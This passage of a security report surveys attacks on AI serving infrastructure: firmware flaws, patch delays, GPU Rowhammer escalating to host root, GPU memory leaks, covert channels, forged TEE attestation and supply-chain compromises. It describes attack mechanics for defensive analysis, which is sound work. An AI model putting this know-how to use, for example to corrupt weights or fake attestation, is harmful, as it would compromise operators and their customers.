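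Supermicro's fix added tests for suspicious entries in the table. The security company Binarly bypassed them by supplying a substitute table (CVE-2025-7937), and found a related flaw that allowed the check to be bypassed on another board (CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro published fixes for both in September 2025, eight months after the first fix. An attacker needs administrator access to the controller to use any of these flaws, so they are mainly useful for staying on a server after breaking in.

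### How long repairs take at each layer

Fixing a Python library is usually quick. Hugging Face fixed the Transformers configuration flaw ten days after the report, and the shop could have installed the new version by rebuilding one container and restarting its engine. With a second copy of the engine running, customers would not have noticed the restart. The main difficulty is checking that the new version still works with everything else.

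The Container Toolkit is installed on the host, so the shop may have to wait for its cloud provider or Linux distributor to supply a fix. In 2024, Amazon had fixed machine images ready within days of NVIDIA's bulletin. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the Amazon Linux update for that flaw to July 20, 2026, which was 19 days after the flaw became public. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260216175* (2026) lists a SUSE update for CVE-2024-0132 dated February 2026, almost 17 months after NVIDIA's first fix. SUSE may have fixed other versions of its products earlier, but some customers evidently received the fix very late.

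Installing a new driver is more disruptive because the operator must first stop every program using the GPUs, and often has to restart the server. For a service like the shop's, the operator can move work away from one server at a time. Updates are harder to arrange while a large model is training, because thousands of GPUs work in step and stopping one server normally stops the whole job. The job then resumes from its last checkpoint and loses the work done since.

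*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on about 16,000 GPUs, with 466 interruptions. Only 47 were planned, for reasons that included firmware upgrades and configuration changes. The GPUs still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A company with Meta's automation can therefore keep its servers up to date during a long run, but a smaller operator without it has a strong reason to postpone updates until the run ends.

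Firmware takes the longest to patch because each fix passes through more companies. After AMI fixed MegaRAC, each server maker had to adapt the fix to its own boards and test it before operators could install it, usually with some downtime. CISA confirmed attacks 106 days after AMI released the fix. An update that fails partway through can also leave a server unusable until a technician repairs it by hand, so careful operators test updates on a few machines first.

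During that wait, an operator can keep the controllers on a separate network that only administrators' machines can reach. That would have stopped an outsider from using the MegaRAC flaw, but not an intruder who already controlled the server and could use the internal connection.

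## Hardware faults, memory leaks and protected execution on GPUs

All the software described so far relies on the GPU to return data as it was stored and to keep each program's data separate. Researchers have shown that some GPUs fail at each of these tasks, even with every update installed.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

A GPU's main memory holds each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge slowly leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds. To read a cell, the memory must activate its whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows nearby. If a program activates a row thousands of times between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. The program doesn't need permission to use the neighbouring row, which may belong to someone else.

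This effect, called Rowhammer, has been a problem in CPU memory for more than a decade. Memory makers responded by adding a tracker that detects heavily used rows and gives the neighbouring rows an extra refresh. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it by also accessing decoy rows.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. They tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. GPU memory responds slowly, so they used many threads at once to activate rows fast enough. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of one row between refreshes. They found eight bit flips after testing four memory banks for about 30 hours each. The same tests produced none on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

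### What one flipped bit does to a model

A single bit flip can ruin a model if it hits the right bit of a weight. A common 16-bit format divides each number into one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. The exponent bits hold a whole number *e*, and the format multiplies the fraction part by 2 to the power *e* − 15.

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction part is 1 and *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, which gives 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to *e*, making it 30, or 11110. This multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, which no user would notice.

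Trained weights are nearly always smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes them enormous. The effect is even larger in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits that many language models use, where the flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

Lin and colleagues tried four of their bit flips on five image-recognition models: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Two flips hit the top exponent bit and cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two hit fraction bits and had almost no effect. The attacker couldn't choose which weight to hit, but could move the model's data around until the flip hit a weight where it did damage, which took about eight attempts on average.

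The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, and the victim's memory manager to reuse freed memory immediately. It also required error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra check bits with the data and can repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000 it takes up about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 GB, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. Many operators leave it off for those reasons. The Hacker News (2025) reported in July that NVIDIA was urging customers to turn it on.

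### From damaging a model to controlling the host

In 2026, three groups showed that GPU Rowhammer can give an attacker control of the whole computer. All three attacked page tables, which map a program's memory addresses to physical locations. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as users' data.

The attacker first arranges for one of their own page tables to occupy a memory location with a known weak bit. Flipping that bit redirects an entry to another page table, which the attacker can then edit like ordinary data. This lets the attacker's program read and change anything in the GPU's memory. Each entry also specifies whether an address belongs to the GPU or the host, and the attacker can change this setting to try to reach the host's memory.

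The main obstacle is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can use. Many Ubuntu Linux systems leave it off by default. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) gained access to all of the host's memory in an average of 63 seconds, and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) obtained root (full administrative) access. Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer, removed that condition. The attack used the part of the host's memory that the IOMMU must leave open so that the GPU can send messages to its driver. The driver did not check the length given in those messages, so a false length made it copy too much data and overwrite part of the kernel's memory, which gave the attacker root. The group also found dozens of other places where the driver used data from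 the GPU without checking it.

| Attack | GPUs on which bits flipped | ECC | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | off | not involved | ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards | off | off | read and changed all host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | off | off | root on the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | off | on | root on the host |
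| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | on, A6000 only | on or off | root on the host |

Larger tests suggest that the first A6000 tested was not unusually vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found bit flips on 16 of 17 A6000s, though the number per gigabyte varied from 233 to 4,051. Eight cards from the next generation, the RTX 6000 Ada, had none. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card.

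An attacker with full access to the GPU can sabotage a model in ways that are harder to notice than a crash. GPUBreach changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, in the GPU's memory. The change cut the accuracy of all five image models to about 0.1% and altered their running time by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the change, and users normally can't inspect the code on the GPU.

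### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

ECC stopped all four of these attacks because they produced too few flips to put two in the same small group of bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produces far more. Earlier attacks had mostly accessed the decoy rows as often as the rows that caused the flips. GPUThor concentrates its accesses on the rows that cause flips while still evading the tracker, and it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

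The group's tests indicate that NVIDIA's ECC stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error elsewhere, in which case the hardware mistakenly flips a fourth bit and lets the program continue with bad data.

With ECC on, four banks of an A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU and required a reset. These errors occurred about once an hour. With a typical cloud repair time of 20 minutes, an attacker could keep a server out of service more than a fifth of the time.

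The attacker could also exploit the detected errors, because programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after each one. That was long enough to gain root if the IOMMU was off. The undetected error let the attacker gain root even with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

The last result is the most worrying, but it is based on one undetected error on one card. The cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't let the group turn ECC on. GPUThor also caused no flips on any of the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the group tested. NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs for large models use this kind of memory. The HBM in the A100 and its successors has its own error correction, which can hide single flips, so the lack of visible flips doesn't prove that the memory is immune.

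NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, relayed a notice recommending ECC together with the IOMMU and warned against relying on ECC alone. The notice also recommends data-centre products where security matters most. According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That applies more to the attacks that use detected errors than to the one that uses the undetected error. A driver update can't fully fix a weakness in memory chips. GPUThor also has no CVE number, so scanners that look for CVE numbers won't report it.

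All of these attackers had to run their own code on the GPU. A customer who only sends messages to the shop's agent can't do that, but a malicious package in the engine could. The shop would then be at risk of an escape to the host even if nobody else used its GPU.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

Some GPUs have leaked data without any hardware fault, because they didn't clear memory between programs. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits described such a flaw, LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The company didn't find the flaw in NVIDIA GPUs.

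The flaw concerned local memory, a small, fast area shared by threads working on the same part of a calculation. An attacker's program on the same machine could start after the victim's and copy whatever data remained there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, it recovered about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of the victim's program. That added up to about 181 MB for one question to a 7-billion-parameter language model running in llama.cpp, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy.

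The remedy is to clear local memory before another program can use it. Apple fixed the flaw in its newest chips at the time but left some older devices exposed. AMD announced a protective mode that administrators would have to turn on.

Clearing memory doesn't help against an attacker who can read it while the victim's program is running. GPUBreach tested this on cuPQC, an NVIDIA cryptography library, and captured the full secret key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though the key was in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.

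### Leaks through shared caches and links

A program can also learn about another program by timing its own work. GPUs keep recently used data in a cache, which is faster than main memory. An attacker fills part of the cache with data, waits, and then times a second read of the same data. A slow read means another program has displaced the attacker's data from the cache.

*Spy in the GPU Box* (2023) showed that cache attacks work between GPUs. The test server used NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which let a program on one GPU use another's cache. Two cooperating programs could exchange about 4 MB a second through the cache. A program spying on a victim got much less information, but it could identify which application was running and how many units a layer of a neural network had.

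*NVBleed* (2025) measured traffic on NVLink, the connection between Nvidia GPUs. Cooperating programs exchanged just over 70 kilobits a second, with errors in 4.78% of the bits. A spying program could also tell 18 applications apart with high accuracy, and some information leaked between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

These transfer rates are for a covert channel, in which the attacker already has a program on the victim's side sending data out. That program could move the 14 GB model from the earlier example in about an hour at 4 MB a second, but would need more than 18 days at 70 kilobits a second. Neither rate measures how quickly an outsider could steal a model from a program that isn't cooperating, and nobody has shown that an outsider could copy a full set of weights this way.

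Operators can avoid most of these leaks by giving each customer whole GPUs and not letting customers share the links between GPUs. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, available on some of its GPUs, is a cheaper compromise that divides one GPU's memory and processors into separate partitions.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Separating customers from each other doesn't protect them from the provider that runs the machine. If the shop rents a server, the provider's administrators can normally read the shop's model and its customers' conversations. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to prevent this.

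On the CPU, protected execution usually relies on a confidential virtual machine, based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and stops the hypervisor from reading it. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the H100. In confidential mode, the H100 blocks the host from accessing GPU memory, and the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange. The H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory, because NVIDIA treats the package that contains the processor and the memory as secure.

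The shop needs evidence that the provider has turned all this on. Attestation provides it through signed reports on the hardware and software a machine is running. Each H100 contains a private key, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. The shop's virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number, along with fingerprints of the GPU's firmware and settings. The number proves that the report is new. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with values that NVIDIA publishes.

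The CPU signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The shop should send the key that decrypts its model only when both reports are satisfactory.

A valid report shows which software started, but that software may still have flaws. If the shop ran an inference engine that accepted pickle data from strangers, an attacker could take over the engine inside the protected area while the reports remained valid. Some information also remains visible outside that area. Lin and colleagues cite research in which details of the messages between CPU and GPU leaked information in confidential mode. They list GPUBreach's effect on that mode as unknown.

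### Physical attacks on protected machines

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU's half of this arrangement. They built a device that fits between a server's DDR5 memory module and its socket and records the data passing through. The parts were readily available and cost less than $1,000. The attacker also needs administrative control of the server's operating system.

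The recorded data is encrypted, but when a program writes the same value to the same address twice, server processors produce the same encrypted result. By watching for these repetitions while the processor performed a known calculation, the researchers could work out secret keys. They recovered Intel's attestation keys from a server that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

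With an attestation key, an attacker can sign a report that falsely identifies an ordinary virtual machine as a protected one. This also defeats NVIDIA's protection, although the researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU, because the GPU's report alone isn't evidence that the program using the GPU is inside a TEE. The customer has to rely on the CPU's report for that. The researchers showed that an AI service could run unprotected and still give customers convincing evidence that it was protected.

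The device can't record data from an H100's own memory in the same way, because that memory is inside the GPU's package and has no socket. Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail had used similar devices on older DDR4 memory. One of them, Battering RAM, needed only about $50 of equipment.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their TEEs are designed to prevent, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix. That position is reasonable for a company that runs servers in its own locked building, but harder to reconcile with the main reason for renting a confidential machine, which is to avoid trusting the provider. The provider's technicians can open the server and its administrators control the operating system, so together they have all the access TEE.fail requires.

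TEEs still protect against remote intruders in the provider's systems and against curious administrators who never enter the building. A customer who fears the provider itself needs to know where the machine is and who can physically access it, which attestation reports don't show.

### Chips altered before delivery

Researchers have shown that it is also technically possible for a buyer's hardware to be malicious when it arrives. In 2016, a University of Michigan group built a processor with a hidden circuit called A2, about as small as a single logic gate. An unusual series of instructions slowly charged a capacitor in the circuit, and once it was full, the attacker's program gained the processor's highest privileges. Ordinary testing was very unlikely to trigger it. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins added a two-dollar chip to the circuit board of a Cisco firewall, using about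 $200 of equipment. When the firewall started, the chip created an administrator account for the attacker.

Governments have tampered with equipment in transit. An internal US National Security Agency document, published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance implants and sending the packages on to their buyers. The document doesn't describe changes to processor designs.

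Two well-known claims about AI and server hardware remain unproven. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards used by Apple, Amazon and others. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it. Bloomberg stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over supposed backdoors in its H20 AI chip. NVIDIA denied that they existed, and the regulator published no technical evidence.

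No public case shows criminals or spies using a deliberately altered GPU against an AI system. But few buyers could find a circuit like A2 among the billions of transistors in a modern GPU. Attestation would not expose it either, because the altered GPU would still contain a genuine key and run genuine firmware, so it would sign a valid report.

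## How these risks compare with those of ordinary software

Programmers made most of the mistakes described so far long before anyone deployed a language model. They left network ports open, accepted pickle data from untrusted sources and installed hijacked packages. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether AI systems need special protection.

### Two positions

One view is that these are familiar flaws in new products. An attacker who sends pickle data to an inference engine exploits the same mistake as one who sends it to any other Python server, and the fix is the same. Developers already know how to require logins and avoid injection flaws, and operators know how to install updates and separate networks, but AI projects grew quickly and skipped much of this work. On this view, special AI security products and rules draw money away from basic measures that would have stopped nearly every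 known attack.

The other position is that AI systems need ordinary security and further protection. An expert can read an ordinary program's source code, but nobody can read billions of weights and predict what a model will do. Defenders of ordinary software assume that a data file does nothing by itself, but a model's settings file can run code. They also expect malicious code to eventually do something suspicious, such as open a connection, but an attacker can change a model's answers without making the computer do anything unusual. Gao and colleagues take this position, arguing that past attacks on AI software, which targeted only the computer, have created "a false sense of security".

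### SolarWinds, Log4Shell and XZ Utils

Three well-known attacks and flaws in ordinary software resemble ones in AI software. In 2019, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. In early 2020, they inserted a backdoor into an update while SolarWinds' build system was compiling it. The company signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers received it. The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM also produced a malicious release with a valid signature, but that release was on PyPI for less than two hours, while the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months.

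Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. Log4j acted on special expressions in the text it recorded, and one kind could make it fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker only had to get a program to record such an expression, for example by typing it into a login form. Many companies didn't know they used Log4j, because it came as part of another package. The first fix was incomplete, as was the first fix for NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. The LangChain flaw had a similar cause, since LangChain also acted on special markers in text that a stranger could influence.

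Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, compression software included in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 this person added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. A side effect also exposed the March attack on LiteLLM. But the XZ attacker didn't need to steal a publishing token, because the project had given them the right to publish. Nobody is publicly known to have taken over an AI project this way.

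These cases favour the first position. The attackers behind SolarWinds and XZ Utils were also more careful than any group known to have attacked AI software.

### What the vulnerability records show

If AI software has its own kinds of flaw, they should appear in public vulnerability records. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, looked for them in 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They selected advisories that mentioned terms such as "llm", "openai" or "vllm", then counted the types of weakness listed in each. The table gives some of the most common types, and an advisory can list more than one.

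| Weakness | Times listed | A flaw of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 24 | Langflow's code check, which ran code from strangers |
| Unsafe deserialization | 22 | vLLM's pickle channels |
| Command injection (two overlapping categories) | 22 and 19 | `mcp-remote`'s handling of login addresses |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | a chat page that runs a script hidden in a reply |
| Path traversal | 18 | a file name that leads outside the intended folder |
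| SQL injection | 11 | LiteLLM's key lookup |

The group found no weakness specific to language models, which is good evidence that AI developers repeat old mistakes but weaker evidence that there are no new kinds of weakness. People who file advisories choose from a catalogue of weaknesses that mostly predates language models, so they are likely to give an unfamiliar problem a familiar label. Shifat and colleagues give the example of spacy-llm, a text-processing library whose advisory correctly lists code injection. That label doesn't show that the attack works through prompt templates and text the model generates.

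The group also classified 100 of the advisories using a list of AI risks from OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance. Forty-four involved the supply chain, 20 involved a model with more power than it needed, and 18 involved prompt injection. More than a third of the 100 had several labels, often because a prompt influenced a tool that could run commands.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that an attacker can exploit only if a model takes part. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers examined how each attack worked. Only 41 were of this kind. In 20 of these, the program ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written. In most of the others, the model wrote a harmful database query or chose a harmful action. Twenty-one of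 the 41 (51.2%) were rated critical, compared with about 20% of the flaws in Shifat and colleagues' sample.

The two samples differ too much for a direct comparison. Shifat and colleagues selected advisories by keyword, and 35 of their 295 concerned packages that had little to do with language models. Ma and colleagues selected flaws by how they worked, and programs that run whatever a model writes tend to have severe flaws. They also chose components from a programme that pays researchers for finding bugs, which may attract people to the most serious ones. With only 41 flaws, chance alone could have moved the critical share anywhere between about 37% and 66%. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper's abstract puts the critical share 15.5% above that of other flaws in AI systems, while its main text gives 28.8%.

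Both studies fit the same explanation. Flaws that depend on a model are rare, at about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities Ma and colleagues collected, but they are often serious because developers have connected the model to something powerful. The coding mistake is usually an old one, but the source of the dangerous text is new: it comes from the model, which developers may trust more than a stranger.

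### How many packages an AI system depends on

Gao and colleagues argue that AI software is also more exposed because it uses more packages. They counted 14 direct and indirect dependencies for `requests`, a popular Python package for fetching web pages, and 305 for Transformers. The count for `requests` includes packages needed only for development, and the count for Transformers probably does too, so an ordinary installation would bring in fewer.

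The risk of a compromise grows almost in proportion to the number of packages. If attackers have an independent chance *p* of compromising each package in a given year, the chance that they compromise at least one of *n* packages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.01%, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁴, or 0.14%, for `requests` and 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁵, or 3.0%, for Transformers.

The rate of 0.01% is only an illustration. At that rate, attackers would compromise a typical package once in 10,000 years, yet they compromised LiteLLM twice in eight months. Attackers prefer packages that many people use or that have access to valuable keys, so no single rate fits every package. A large project may also be harder to attack than a small one with a single maintainer.

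The assumption that packages fail independently is doubtful too, because they share maintainers, publishing systems and security tools. The poisoned Trivy scanner led to malicious versions of both LiteLLM and telnyx. If the rate for each package stays the same, such links cluster failures, making it less likely that at least one package fails in a given year but more likely that several fail at once, which is harder for an operator to contain. The calculation also treats every compromise as harmful, although a user who doesn't install the malicious version is unaffected.

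*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models. Thirty-three had files listing the packages they needed, and 25 of those files allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Specifying an exact version protects against a malicious new release but keeps any flaws already in that version. About 20% of exact versions were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of looser version ranges.

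Half of the flaws in these dependencies had existed for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with a median of 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI packages get less scrutiny, but the comparison is weak evidence for that because their figure partly describes ordinary software. TensorFlow, Django (a framework for building websites) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) accounted for 71% of the 890 flaws they counted.

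The repositories were also fairly old, created in 2021 on average, and many hold research code rather than products. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a change that addressed a vulnerability. A company that builds on such a repository should probably assume that nobody is maintaining its dependency list. The study doesn't show whether the code ever uses the vulnerable parts of these packages, or how often ordinary projects of the same age have the same problem.

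### Whether AI developers pay less attention to security

Gao and colleagues also tested whether AI software developers discuss supply-chain security more than other developers do. They collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (bug reports, questions and proposed code changes) from 50 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub and, for comparison, 302,033 from 50 popular Linux-related projects, such as Node.js and Podman. One language model picked out discussions that might concern a safeguard against supply-chain attacks, and a stronger one checked them. In a sample that two researchers reviewed by hand, this method found 97.8% of the relevant discussions, but about a fifth of those it selected were irrelevant.

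Machine-learning projects and ordinary software projects paid similar attention to safeguards. In most projects, only a few percent of discussions concerned one. The share was 1.4% for PyTorch, 1.8% for TensorFlow, 0.9% for Keras, 3.1% for Transformers and 2.8% for Node.js. Among the machine-learning projects, the basic frameworks generally had lower shares than the applications built on them, even though a compromised framework would affect far more people.

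Even these low figures probably overstate developers' interest in security. The most common topic was pinning versions, and the discussions showed that developers mostly wanted to get the same results each time. Developers rarely discussed stronger safeguards. Only six of the 50 machine-learning projects had at least ten discussions of isolating code, and none had that many about reserving package names before an attacker could register them. PyTorch's developers had not reserved the name torchtriton.

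Some maintainers also resisted changes meant to improve security. Two proposals asked PyTorch to stop requiring packages it didn't strictly need, to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack. The maintainers rejected both as not valuable enough. PyTorch accepted 64% of its completed security proposals, while most of the machine-learning projects accepted between 75% and 90%.

These findings don't support the idea that AI developers are unusually careless. Gao and colleagues argue that giving security similar attention isn't enough, because attackers can harm a model in ways that don't apply to other software. But the number of discussions is a rough measure. A project can have excellent security that its developers rarely discuss in public, and the share of discussions about security falls when users ask more questions about other things.

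### How soon attackers use a disclosed flaw

Attackers can now exploit even a little-known AI tool within hours of a flaw's publication. In April 2026, LMDeploy's developers disclosed that the inference engine would fetch an image from any address a user supplied, including addresses inside the operator's network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records an attack on a decoy server 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main advisory database. The attacker used the image feature to look for cloud credentials, databases and other internal services. No exploit code was public, but the advisory named the vulnerable file and the missing check.

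That interval understates the warning time, because LMDeploy had published the advisory on its own GitHub page three and a half days before the attack. The disclosure of LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw followed a similar pattern. An operator who follows only the main database can lose most of the warning time.

For software in general, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication of the CVE to evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But attackers had used 23.4% of the flaws on or before the day of publication. That share was 23.6% in 2024 and about 29% in 2025 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026), so it has not risen or fallen steadily.

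The 12-hour figure for AI tools and the 80-day figure for other software aren't directly comparable. The first is for one flaw on a server that Sysdig had set up to attract attackers, while the second is a median across hundreds of flaws, some of which attackers ignored for months. Attackers can exploit ordinary software quickly too, and were using Log4Shell before most people had heard of it. The LMDeploy case is notable mainly because LMDeploy has a small following compared with vLLM or Ollama, so operators of obscure AI tools can't count on attackers overlooking them.

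Only 28 of the 495 flaws, or 5.7%, were in AI products, although many organizations have only recently started using these products. Website-management systems such as WordPress and their add-ons accounted for a third. Garrity also reports attacks on two Langflow flaws that were missing from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. The catalog's gaps extend beyond AI, since it included only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoys.

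The evidence is mixed on whether attacks are becoming more common. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. VulnCheck, which includes less severe flaws, found that the number exploited within a month of publication stayed close to 200.

### AI-assisted bug finding

Language models can help attackers turn a short description of a flaw into a working attack. Sysdig argues that a detailed advisory is already a good prompt for this, though it doesn't show that the LMDeploy attacker used a model. Developers often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, a practice known as an embargo. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that an open-source fix may become visible before the new version is ready,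 and that an AI agent can work out the flaw from it. Maintainers then have to release fixes faster. This affects all open-source software, but AI tools are especially exposed because so many of them are developed in public.

The same models help defenders find flaws first. Yang, Lin and colleagues (*Rise From The Ashes*, 2026) used them to examine how PyTorch passes tensors between Python and the faster languages underneath. The code on each side can look correct on its own while making a wrong assumption about the other. The group found 31 new bugs, and PyTorch's maintainers have confirmed 26 and accepted their fixes for 20. Fuzzing tools that also use language models had missed 30 of the 31. Some of the bugs could cause memory errors like those that attackers exploit, although the group didn't build an attack from each one.

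So far, attackers have exploited flaws found by AI about as often as vulnerabilities in general. Garrity identified 1,061 such flaws, of which attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities in the same period. But the figures end in mid-2026, and attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public. The figures also leave out flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, so they don't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI.

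The burden on maintainers is clearer. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts how worthless AI-written reports led the project to stop paying for bug reports in February. Later reports were much better, but there were more of them, and each took hours or days to assess. Many described real bugs that weren't security flaws, and few included a fix.

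A Linux Foundation survey found a similar strain elsewhere. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that low-quality AI submissions affect large projects most, and that those projects' maintainers now rank burnout as their greatest concern. Maintainers who receive too many reports may miss an important one, like the unanswered report about llama.cpp's RPC server.

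People who use a model to find bugs can do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Maintainers would benefit even more if each report came with a reliable fix.

Ma and colleagues tested whether AI agents could write such fixes. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involve a model's output, 10.8 percentage points less than for other flaws in AI software. In one case, a model could write a database command that created files on the server. The agent's fix rejected queries containing any word on a forbidden list, which also blocked harmless queries containing the word "attach". The human developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous operation. The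 gap was much smaller for the best combination of agent and model, which repaired 22 of the 41 model-related flaws (54%) and 42 of the 75 others (56%). Newer models probably do better, so the average gap may not last.

### What is the same, and what differs in degree or in kind

Most of the accidental flaws are the same as in other software, and attackers use the same methods to steal publishing tokens or infect a server's firmware. An experienced administrator who had never used vLLM would recognize an open socket that accepts pickle data and know that it needed a login or a safer format.

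Some of these risks differ only in degree from those of ordinary software. AI software often has more dependencies, and a gateway holds more valuable keys than most web applications. Fast development also lets old mistakes spread, as when engines copied the ShadowMQ code from each other. Files that mix data with code are a risk in ordinary software too. Office documents have been able to carry small programs called macros since the 1990s, and attackers abused them so often that in 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet. The safetensors format similarly keeps executable code out of model weight files.

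Tampering with a model's behaviour is fundamentally different from tampering with ordinary software, because nobody can specify the right answer to every possible input. A tester can check whether a shop's payment program adds up an order correctly, but can't try every sentence that might trigger a hidden instruction in a model. An independent developer can also check an open-source program by compiling its source code and comparing the result with the published version, but can rarely check a large model by retraining it. Training would cost far too much, the publisher may not have released the data, and small differences in the calculations could still produce different weights.

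Prompt injection also differs fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. LiteLLM's developers could fix SQL injection by separating data from commands, and Log4j's developers could switch off the feature behind Log4Shell. No comparable fix exists for a customer-service agent, which has to interpret what customers write. Developers can train the model to resist hidden instructions but can't guarantee that it always will.

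The first position is right about most attacks that criminals have carried out, so an operator with little time should start with ordinary security. The second is right about the model itself. Attackers already use prompt injection, but the evidence for tampering with weights and compilers still comes from laboratories.

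## Defences that span the layers and what each would have stopped

Patching is necessary, but it does not protect against a hijacked release, and an operator who patches promptly can be the first to install one. Other controls can keep a bad component out or limit what it can reach. Each works at several layers and has drawbacks.

### Pinning by hash

Pinning by hash is stricter than pinning a version number. The shop records the hash of each approved file in a lock file, and the installer refuses any file that doesn't match. The March malware passed pip's ordinary check against PyPI's own list, but it would not have matched a hash the shop had recorded earlier. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many developers use for pinning, records only names and versions.

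A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody approved it, but the file may already have been unsafe then. A team that created its lock file during the March attack could have pinned the malicious version.

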